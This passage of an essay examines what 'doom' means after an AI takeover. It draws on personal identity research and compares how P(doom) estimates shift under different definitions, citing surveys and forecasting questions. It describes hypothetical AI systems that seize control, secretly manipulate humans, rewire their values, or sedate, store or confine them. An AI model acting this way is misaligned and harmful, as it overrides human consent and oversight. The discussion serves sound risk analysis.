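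The cause of a change also matters. Parfit allowed that someone's character can continue through changes that she makes deliberately, or that come with age and experience. He didn't think it continues through radical, unwanted changes caused by tampering with her brain.

On this view, an AI that replaces a woman's desires but leaves her memories alone destroys part of what matters in her survival and keeps part of it. There may be no fact about whether she is still there beyond how much is left and how it changed.

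### Which changes make someone seem like a different person?

Psychologists have studied which parts of a mind ordinary people think matter most to remaining the same person. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) told 148 Americans about Jim, who needs a partial brain transplant after a car accident. Depending on the version, he comes out unchanged or loses his ability to recognise objects, his memories, his desires or his conscience. Participants rated how far they agreed that he was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience.

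In a second experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each removed one trait and changed nothing else. They rated how much the person would change, from 0% (the same person as before) to 100% (completely different).

| Kind of trait | Example | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Empathy for the suffering of others | 60.7% |
| Personality | Shyness | 51.8% |
| Desires and preferences | Wanting to be a doctor | 40.4% |
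| Memories | Time spent with parents | 39.2% |
| Perception | Seeing colour | 37.7% |

Another 79 people imagined meeting a friend they had last seen 40 years earlier, at age 25. Changes in the friend's moral traits again most affected whether his "true self" seemed different, averaging 62%. New likes and dislikes, such as coming to hate exercise, averaged about 31%. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists Feldman and Wong's successful 2025 replication of this research.

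These cases were all imaginary, so Strohminger and Nichols (2015) studied real ones in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*. They recruited, through online support groups, 248 relatives and friends of people with one of three diseases. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, which is best known for destroying memory, and 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often makes people dishonest, tactless or cold. The other 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement and served as a comparison. Three-quarters of the participants described a spouse or partner, and most saw the patient every day.

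They rated the patient's symptoms and how much the patient had changed on 30 traits, half of them moral, such as honesty and loyalty, and the rest non-moral, such as creativity and humour. They also answered four questions about identity, including how far the patient was "still the same person underneath", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average answers to that question were 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia, although all three diseases had disrupted daily life about equally.

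In a statistical model comparing symptoms, moral change had by far the strongest link with seeming like a different person (a standardised coefficient of 0.73). Trouble with language had a weak link (0.15), and memory loss had no detectable link. Memory may matter more than this suggests, though. In the Alzheimer's group alone, the coefficient for memory loss was 0.28, against just over 0.5 for moral change. The memory result wasn't statistically significant, but with only 114 people the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

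If the findings apply to a takeover, people's reactions would depend heavily on what the AI edited. A man who came back with new hobbies and a different taste in music would seem much the same to his wife. If he came back with no concern for anyone else's pain, she might feel that she had lost him. Making people morally better wouldn't necessarily prevent this reaction. According to *Investigating the Moral Self*, a research summary, Prinz and Nichols found in 2016 that moral improvement also disrupts identity more than memory loss does.

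But these studies measure how people seem to others, not whether they still exist, and none of them asked the patients. A woman who says her husband has become a stranger may still visit him every day, and she would be horrified if the hospital treated him as a new patient with no family. Even when Jim lost his whole conscience, the average rating was less than one point past neutral. Participants may have meant that he had changed terribly, not that the old Jim was dead.

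### One change at three speeds

Suppose an AI wants humans who obey it cheerfully, feel nothing for strangers and care mainly about weaving carpets. A 30-year-old nurse doesn't fit this description. For simplicity, assume she has 100 desires and values worth counting, and the AI wants to replace all of them.

In the overnight case, she goes to bed worrying about a patient and wakes up wanting wool. She remembers the patient's name but can't see why she was worried. Greenblatt's definition counts her as dead unless she gave informed consent to the change, and her family might agree that she is dead. Parfit would say that her memories, beliefs and skills still connect her to the person she was, but that a large part of what mattered is gone.

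Bernard Williams's *The Self and the Future* (1970) gives a reason to think she survives. If someone told people that he would torture them tomorrow, but would first wipe their memories and give them different characters, most would still be afraid, and the added news might make them more afraid. Similarly, if the AI said that it would torture the weaver in the morning, the nurse would have good reason to dread it, which is hard to explain if the weaver is someone else.

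Over fifty years, the AI instead replaces two of her 100 original desires each year by adjusting her brain slightly while she sleeps. She keeps at least 98 of her desires from one year to the next, so she is strongly connected to the woman she was the year before. By 80, she has none of the desires she had at 30.

She is continuous with the nurse at every step, and it would be very odd to pick a year in which she died. She is also much better off than in the overnight case, because on average she keeps about half of her original desires over the fifty years. But she has lost a useful protection, because she may not object to the change. At 55, with half her old values left, she might notice what was happening and object, or she might already have lost the values that would make her want to. Soares's worry about people who accept each step applies here.

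Most people want very different things at 80 than they did at 30, and nobody thinks ageing has killed them. The nurse differs from them because nothing in her experience explains her new desires, just as the captive whose convictions came from drugs differed from the religious convert in how the change happened. So the fifty-year case is best described as something terrible that happens to a living woman, not as her death.

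**Across five generations.** This time the AI never touches anyone's brain. It chooses which stories children hear, introduces suitable couples to each other, and gives more help to parents who weave. Suppose that children would normally share 80% of their parents' values, but the AI's influence reduces this to 60%. If the losses compound, then

share of the original values left after five generations = 0.6⁵ ≈ 8%

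Without the AI, it would have been 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Every mother sees children who are more like her than not. Everyone lives to a good age and dies of natural causes. The AI hasn't altered or killed anyone, yet after about a century the Earth is populated by contented weavers who have almost nothing in common with the people who lived there before.

Dogs are a real example of a change like this. In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a 2026 lecture, Matt Jones describes how wolves that lingered near campfires got warmth and scraps, and over generations gave up freedom for comfort, stressing that proximity rather than force caused the change. *Are we the Wolves now?*, a short forum essay, describes a hypothetical AI that breeds humans more deliberately, for usefulness or predictability. Wolves still exist because only some of them came to the fire. If all of them had, there would be no wolves left,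 even though no one had harmed any.

It is also hard to say whom the AI has wronged. Its matchmaking affects who is born, so the weavers would not have existed without it, and they are glad to be alive. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. The nurse's generation has a stronger complaint, since the AI manipulated them and took away their say in how their children grew up. But that wrong seems much smaller than the replacement of humanity, which a forecast of only deaths and alterations would leave out.

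Someone could reply that values have always changed. Christiano, describing how people who are more relaxed about handing the future to AI see it, noted that we benefit from changes our ancestors would sometimes have wanted to prevent. A farmer from 1700 might be appalled by his descendants' views on religion and marriage. That is a good reason not to treat a low percentage as proof of disaster, since even ordinary change would have erased two-thirds of the original values in this example.

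### When the successors are worse, or better

Torres has a term for what may have happened to humanity in the five-generation case. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023), Torres distinguishes three kinds of extinction:

- Terminal extinction: *Homo sapiens* dies out forever.
- Final extinction: *Homo sapiens* dies out and leaves no successors.
- Normative extinction: humanity has successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

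An AI that killed everyone to make paperclips would cause terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the AI would be our successor. It would also cause normative extinction, because it would lack nearly everything people value.

The weavers are hard to categorize because they are still biologically *Homo sapiens*. In *'Humanity'*, the philosopher Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason. Human beings would survive, but without complex language, art or science, and she thinks humanity would have ended. If she is right, people can be inadequate successors to humanity even if they belong to the same species. The weavers are a less certain case, since they can presumably still reason, and carpets are a kind of art.

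Supporters of human enhancement object to treating replacement as a loss in itself. Torres and Finneron-Burns both quote Bostrom, who argues that humans changing into a new species needn't be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. He suggests that permanently ruling out such a change could be an existential catastrophe. Ord worries that keeping humanity as it is forever would waste most of its potential. Despite their fears about AI, Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that they would like humanity to grow up and transform itself, and that locking civilisation into today's values sounds "outright dystopian". But they call it "supervillain behavior" to kill everyone who gets in the way.

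In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), Torres complains that some writers mislead people by defining "humanity" to include whatever comes after us, so that they can say they oppose human extinction while welcoming the end of our species. Most people take "human extinction" to mean the extinction of *Homo sapiens*, so the complaint is fair when a writer leaves out the definition. It is less fair to Bostrom and Ord, who state theirs.

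Finneron-Burns rejects their definition for a different reason. She thinks humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so being replaced by intelligent machines would be no better than extinction, even if the machines did everything we do. Borrowing from Williams, she allows that this might not matter from the point of view of the universe, but she thinks it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. That kinship explains why many people would mourn the species, but it doesn't show that people who feel closer to a thoughtful machine than to a weaver are mistaken.

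### What separates a chosen future from an imposed one

The weavers and Bostrom's posthumans could both emerge gradually from people alive today. Varying one thing at a time helps show what makes the difference between them.

| What happens over five generations | Did people choose it? | Do they have human descendants or ones who developed from them? | Is the result good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People make themselves wiser and healthier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
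| People rely on machines until they can no longer reason | Yes, step by step | Yes | No |
| An AI secretly makes people wiser and healthier | No | Yes | Yes |
| An AI secretly makes people into weavers | No | Yes | No |
| People stop having children and leave the Earth to kind, conscious machines | Yes | No | Yes |

The first and fourth cases both involve continuity, so something else must distinguish them. Continuity matters mainly in the last case, which Finneron-Burns would call extinction but Bostrom might not.

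Consent isn't enough to make a future good. In the second case, nobody forced anyone to do anything, and people still lost the abilities that made them worth preserving. A change can also be unacceptable even when its result is good. In the third case, most people would probably be glad that their descendants were wiser and healthier, but angry that an AI had arranged this behind everyone's back. *Friendly AI will still be our master*, a philosophy paper, explains this anger with Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree if something can interfere in their choices without considering their interests, even if it happens to be kind.

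So normative extinction depends on the value of the result, while consent determines whether someone has wronged the people who were changed. But the two are connected, because somebody has to judge the result. The weavers' approval is almost worthless as evidence, for the same reason that an emulation's approval is when the AI has edited it to be content. If people had changed themselves over the same period and could have turned back at any time, their descendants' approval would be much stronger evidence.

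Nobody alive today can consent on behalf of people five generations from now. Parents shape their children without permission, and every generation inherits a world it didn't choose. But people can have the power to notice where they are heading and change course, and to pass that power on to their children. They would have this power in the first case but not in the third or fourth.

That power also has to extend to people who don't want to change. Suppose nine-tenths of humanity chose to become something new and the rest preferred to stay as they were. Nobody would have replaced the rest if the majority left them enough land and freedom to go on living as they liked. But if the majority altered them against their will, it would be doing to them what the AI did to the nurse.

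## How the definition changes estimates of doom

People who worry about AI often give a P(doom), their probability that AI leads to disaster. The number is hard to interpret unless they also say which outcomes count as disasters. In 2023, Paul Christiano gave several figures instead of one. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most humans would die because of a takeover at 11%. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, with or without a takeover.

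*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, gives only the 46% figure for Christiano, in a list of individual estimates that follows a sentence about extinction risk. It does warn that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. But a reader who took 46% as Christiano's probability of extinction would greatly overestimate it, since he gave only a 20% chance that most humans would die from any cause in those ten years.

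### One forecast under five definitions

Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI takeover is 20% likely. If it happens, she gives a 25% chance that no trace of anyone is left, 20% that the AI stores scans of everyone but never runs them, 10% that it sedates everyone, 10% that it alters everyone, and 35% that it confines people but lets them live ordinary lives. These numbers are invented and, for simplicity, cover only outcomes in which everyone meets the same fate.

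| What she counts as doom | Outcomes included | Chance given a takeover | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could ever rebuild the people who were lost | No trace | 25% | 5% |
| No living human bodies remain | No trace, stored scans | 45% | 9% |
| Nobody is ever conscious again | No trace, stored scans, sedation | 55% | 11% |
| The AI destroys people, or stores, sedates or alters them in ways they wouldn't accept | All except confinement | 65% | 13% |
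| Humanity loses its long-term potential | All | 100% | 20% |

(The first row assumes that the AI's scans are complete and that enough remains of the altered people's old minds to restore them. If the rewiring destroyed those minds for good, the figure would be 35%.)

The forecaster can report a P(doom) of 5% or 20%, depending on what she counts as doom, without changing what she expects to happen. Two people can also report the same number while expecting very different outcomes. Someone who thinks a takeover is 80% likely could also report 20% if he counts only the cases that leave no trace.

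Real estimates also vary with the definition. One AI safety researcher recently put the chance of a takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Greenblatt's figures then imply about a 9% chance of extinction, and about a 17% chance that any particular person alive today dies because of a takeover. Any of these three numbers could be reported as the researcher's P(doom).

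Definitions explain only part of the disagreement, though. In the invented example, changing the definition changes the estimate by a factor of four. The estimates listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* range from below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. These differ by a factor of roughly ten thousand, so the two must also disagree about what AI will do.

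Some estimates group extinction with other outcomes. In a response to Greenblatt's notes, John Clark Levin gives a 29% chance that humanity either goes extinct or survives only as a tiny fraction in "zoo-like conditions". He gives an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. Readers who think a species is extinct only when its last member dies can't tell how much of the 29% to count as extinction.

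Levin expects few outcomes in the middle, where many people die but many survive. He thinks people would fight back if they saw that the oceans were about to boil, and would either beat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

He says his figures imply that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. He doesn't show the calculation, but the following gives the same answer:

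(29% + half of 8%) ÷ (29% + 8%) = 33 ÷ 37 ≈ 89%

This assumes that every takeover kills at least 1% of people. If 10 of the 63 percentage points came from takeovers that confined people without killing anyone, the average would fall to 33 ÷ 47, or about 70%. So the 89% depends partly on whether a peaceful loss of control counts as a takeover.

### What surveys ask

In December 2025, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people write about AI risk, asked others to pick the mildest scenario they would still consider doom. The options ranged from catastrophic suffering to a future in which everyone is much better off but less equal. In one, an AI keeps about a thousand people alive in a space station forever. In another, an AI freezes humans before its industry overheats the Earth and thaws them once the planet has recovered.

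Only 21 people answered the poll, and about 80% of them didn't count disempowerment as doom. The poll can't show what they would think of permanent storage, because in its scenario the frozen people eventually wake up and go home. Still, it shows that not everyone on that site uses "doom" in the sense of the fourth view, on which comfortable confinement can be an existential catastrophe.

Some people's estimates of doom depend heavily on the definition. One participant estimated that, given artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly what people can), there is a 15% chance of mass death and a 60% chance of disempowerment without mass death. That person's P(doom) is 15% or 75%, depending on whether disempowerment counts. Another commenter thought the intermediate scenarios weren't worth asking about, because people who are powerless and in the way end up dead. If so, the choice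 of definition would rarely matter, but this assumes that the AI has no motive to spare anyone.

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for AI safety leaders asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with a range of 5% to 95%. The question wasn't limited to AI, and one respondent was thinking mostly of events such as nuclear war.

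The respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, "even if humans as they exist today aren't around". A third asked how much control most of us have over our time even now. The 25% median therefore combines estimates based on different definitions, and most of the respondents had already decided that these risks deserved their attention.

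AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks a much larger and less selected group about the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 survey. The latest survey took place in December 2024 and was published in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that its median was 10% and its mean 18.3%. About one in ten invited researchers replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 people.

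This wording covers people stored as scans that nobody ever runs, whether or not they count as surviving, because they are severely and permanently disempowered even if they aren't extinct. It covers people under permanent sedation for the same reason. Confinement is the unclear case, because respondents have to judge whether losing control of the future while keeping a pleasant life is "similarly" severe. In the invented example, the question would cover at least 65% of takeovers and possibly all.

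*Existential risk from AI survey results* describes a survey about futures worth less than their maximum potential, an even broader wording that would include all five outcomes. One commenter remembered answering a similar survey in 2020 and feeling odd about giving 65% to things he expected respected colleagues to put at 10%.

Writers often shorten the AI Impacts question when they report it. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for example, gives the mean answer to one 2023 version, which asked about the next 100 years, as a 14.4% "extinction risk". Portfolio is more careful and warns that the latest figures aren't probabilities of extinction alone. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, objects to the framing of the 2023 question itself and reports critics' complaint that speculation about such risks distracts from present harms such as discrimination.

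Respondents don't seem to study the wording closely anyway. In the 2022 round, the median for AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, but the median for this happening because humans *couldn't control* AI was 10%. The second possibility is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people may have answered the two questions, though, and many answers were close to 5% or 10%, so the difference could be chance. In the latest round, the median researcher expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the median date for when it would be possible to automate every *occupation* was 2098.

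Answers to such similar questions differed by 56 years, which is a good reason not to read much into a difference of a few percentage points between two surveys. Results also depend on who answers. When researchers asked the audience of a public event at Harvard nearly the same question, the mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the figure for AI researchers in 2023. They attribute the gap partly to who chose to attend, but they had also changed the wording slightly, and more than two years had passed.

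### How forecasters define extinction

A forecasting site needs a stricter definition than a survey does, because someone eventually has to decide which forecasts were right. The question *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, uses the definition of a human from Metaculus, another forecasting site. Under this definition, humans are biological creatures who either descend from people of around the year 2000 through a chain of live births or could have children with them. Emulations explicitly don't count, and humanity isn't extinct if even one human is alive anywhere.

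On this definition, stored scans and emulations, even happy ones, don't count as survivors. One participant noted that if everyone uploaded, the emulations who had bet on extinction would win their bets. But a single sedated person would be enough to prevent extinction, as would one whom an AI had rewired to care only about carpets. The definition therefore gives an estimate of 45% in the invented example.

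Another Manifold question, *If humanity survives to 2100*, counts non-biological successors as part of humanity if humans became them voluntarily. It also groups extinction with fates worse than extinction. People who chose to be uploaded would therefore count as survivors, but those whom an AI uploaded by force would not. Greenblatt's test is similar, but it doesn't require people to have actually agreed to the upload.

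In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute instead defined extinction as a human population below 5,000. By this standard, humanity would be extinct if only the thousand people in the space station survived, even though any one of them would prevent extinction under the Metaculus definition. A threshold makes sense for a pandemic or a nuclear war, after which a few scattered survivors might be unable to rebuild a population, but it makes less sense when an AI is looking after a thousand people indefinitely. The threshold also doesn't settle whether an emulation counts towards the population.

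Participants in the tournament separately forecast catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humans within five years. Experts gave AI a 12% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing extinction. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions, gave 2.1% and 0.4%. The experts' estimate for catastrophe was therefore four times their estimate for extinction, and nearly six times the superforecasters' estimate for catastrophe.

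The Institute later brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups disagreed less when they considered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, such as large falls in population or well-being. This suggests that some sceptics reject a particular forecast of extinction without expecting things to go well. But the time period and the outcomes both changed, so it is unclear how much the broader definition reduced the disagreement.

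Forecasts that are only about extinction tend to be low. By late 2025, about 1,800 Metaculus forecasters had answered *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), and their combined forecast was 1%. The forecast was 2% for *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), which covers a shorter period that starts once AGI exists. One reason to be wary of these numbers is that nobody would be left to reward people who correctly predicted extinction.

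A participant under the Manifold question shows how much depends on where a forecaster stops. He multiplied several Metaculus forecasts, now some years old:

| Step | Chance of this step | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI by the start of 2027 | 50% | 50% |
| Superintelligence within three years of that | 48% | 24% |
| The transition goes badly | 50% | 12% |
| An AI catastrophe kills at least 95% of people | 75% | 9% |
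| The survivors die out | 40% | 3.6% |

Under the Metaculus definition, a transition went well if widely held moral ideals guided the future afterwards, so comfortable confinement would presumably count as going badly. Someone who judged a takeover by lost potential could use the 12% figure, while someone asking about extinction would use the later figure of 3.6%. The participant warned that the steps didn't fit together exactly and were probably correlated, which would make the true product higher.

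### Would a different definition change what people should do?

In the notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says people probably shouldn't act very differently if they expect a takeover to kill 25% of people rather than 90%, or if they think it is 10% likely to cause extinction rather than 90%. Either way, humans would lose power and the future would probably be much worse. Levin expects many more deaths than Greenblatt does, but agrees that how many people would die makes little difference on most worldviews.

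Suppose a safety measure reduces the chance of takeover from 20% to 19%. With eight billion people alive, that saves 20 million lives on average if a takeover kills a quarter of them, and 72 million if it kills 90%. Saving either number of people would justify an enormous effort.

Bostrom's model of a woman deciding whether to rush towards superintelligence gives a similar result. She prefers rushing unless the chance that AI kills everyone is above about 97%. If half the people in a takeover instead lived out a normal 40 years in confinement, that threshold would rise only to about 99%. She stands to gain so much from a safe superintelligence that the treatment of survivors hardly affects her decision.

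The definition could matter to someone with a fixed limit on the P(doom) they would accept. A handful of people in the 2025 forum poll said what P(doom) would make developing AGI unacceptable, and their median answer was 1%. With the invented numbers above, a person who applied that limit would tolerate a 4% chance of takeover if only the outcomes that leave no trace counted as doom, but only a 1% chance if every takeover did. If the real chance of takeover is around 2% or 3%, the definition determines whether that person finds the risk acceptable. It makes no difference to someone who thinks a takeover is 20% likely, because every row of the table is then well above the limit.

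Greenblatt's claim is least convincing when people have to choose between bad outcomes. An AI that has nearly won might offer to leave everyone in comfortable confinement if they surrender. If they fight, they have a 10% chance of regaining control and a 90% chance of being wiped out. Someone who cares only about humanity's long-term potential should fight, since surrender is certain to give that potential up, while someone who mainly wants the people now alive to survive should surrender. The two might have agreed about every safety policy before the takeover.

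### Does "everyone dies" have to be literally true?

A speaker can lose trust by getting a distinction wrong, even if it rarely affects decisions. In the 2024 argument over MIRI's wording, one critic said that reasonable people who hear that misaligned AI will kill literally everyone will ask whether it really will, and that the speaker should be able to defend the claim against the best objections. If MIRI couldn't, the critic thought, reasonable potential allies would have to distance themselves.

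This is compatible with Greenblatt's view that the exact death toll should rarely change what people do. He also finds it implausible that a takeover would be overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. A doctor might recommend the same operation whether a tumour was 60% or 95% likely to be fatal, but a patient who was told "it will kill you" could fairly complain if the figure was 60%.

More recent warnings are easier to defend. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Because both men said only that AI "could" kill everyone, the possibility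 that people survive as stored scans or in alien zoos doesn't contradict them. But the definition matters again once someone gives a probability. Ignoring the ten-year deadline, the invented forecaster would reject a figure above 10% if she counted living bodies (9%) and accept it if she asked whether anyone would ever be conscious again (11%).

A headline can also mislead readers about what someone predicted. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The quote is about loss of control, not extinction, and in 2023 Christiano thought most humans would die in only about half of takeovers.

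Even if Sotala is right that most listeners don't care about such differences, the critic has the stronger argument about the word "everyone", because a more accurate claim is easy to state. The invented forecaster can't honestly say that a takeover will kill everyone, whichever definition of death in the table she uses, since she thinks people would go on living ordinary lives in 35% of takeovers. She can say that AI might take control of the future forever and could well kill everyone when it does. That is nearly as short and just as alarming, and it would still be true if the AI kept a few people in a zoo.
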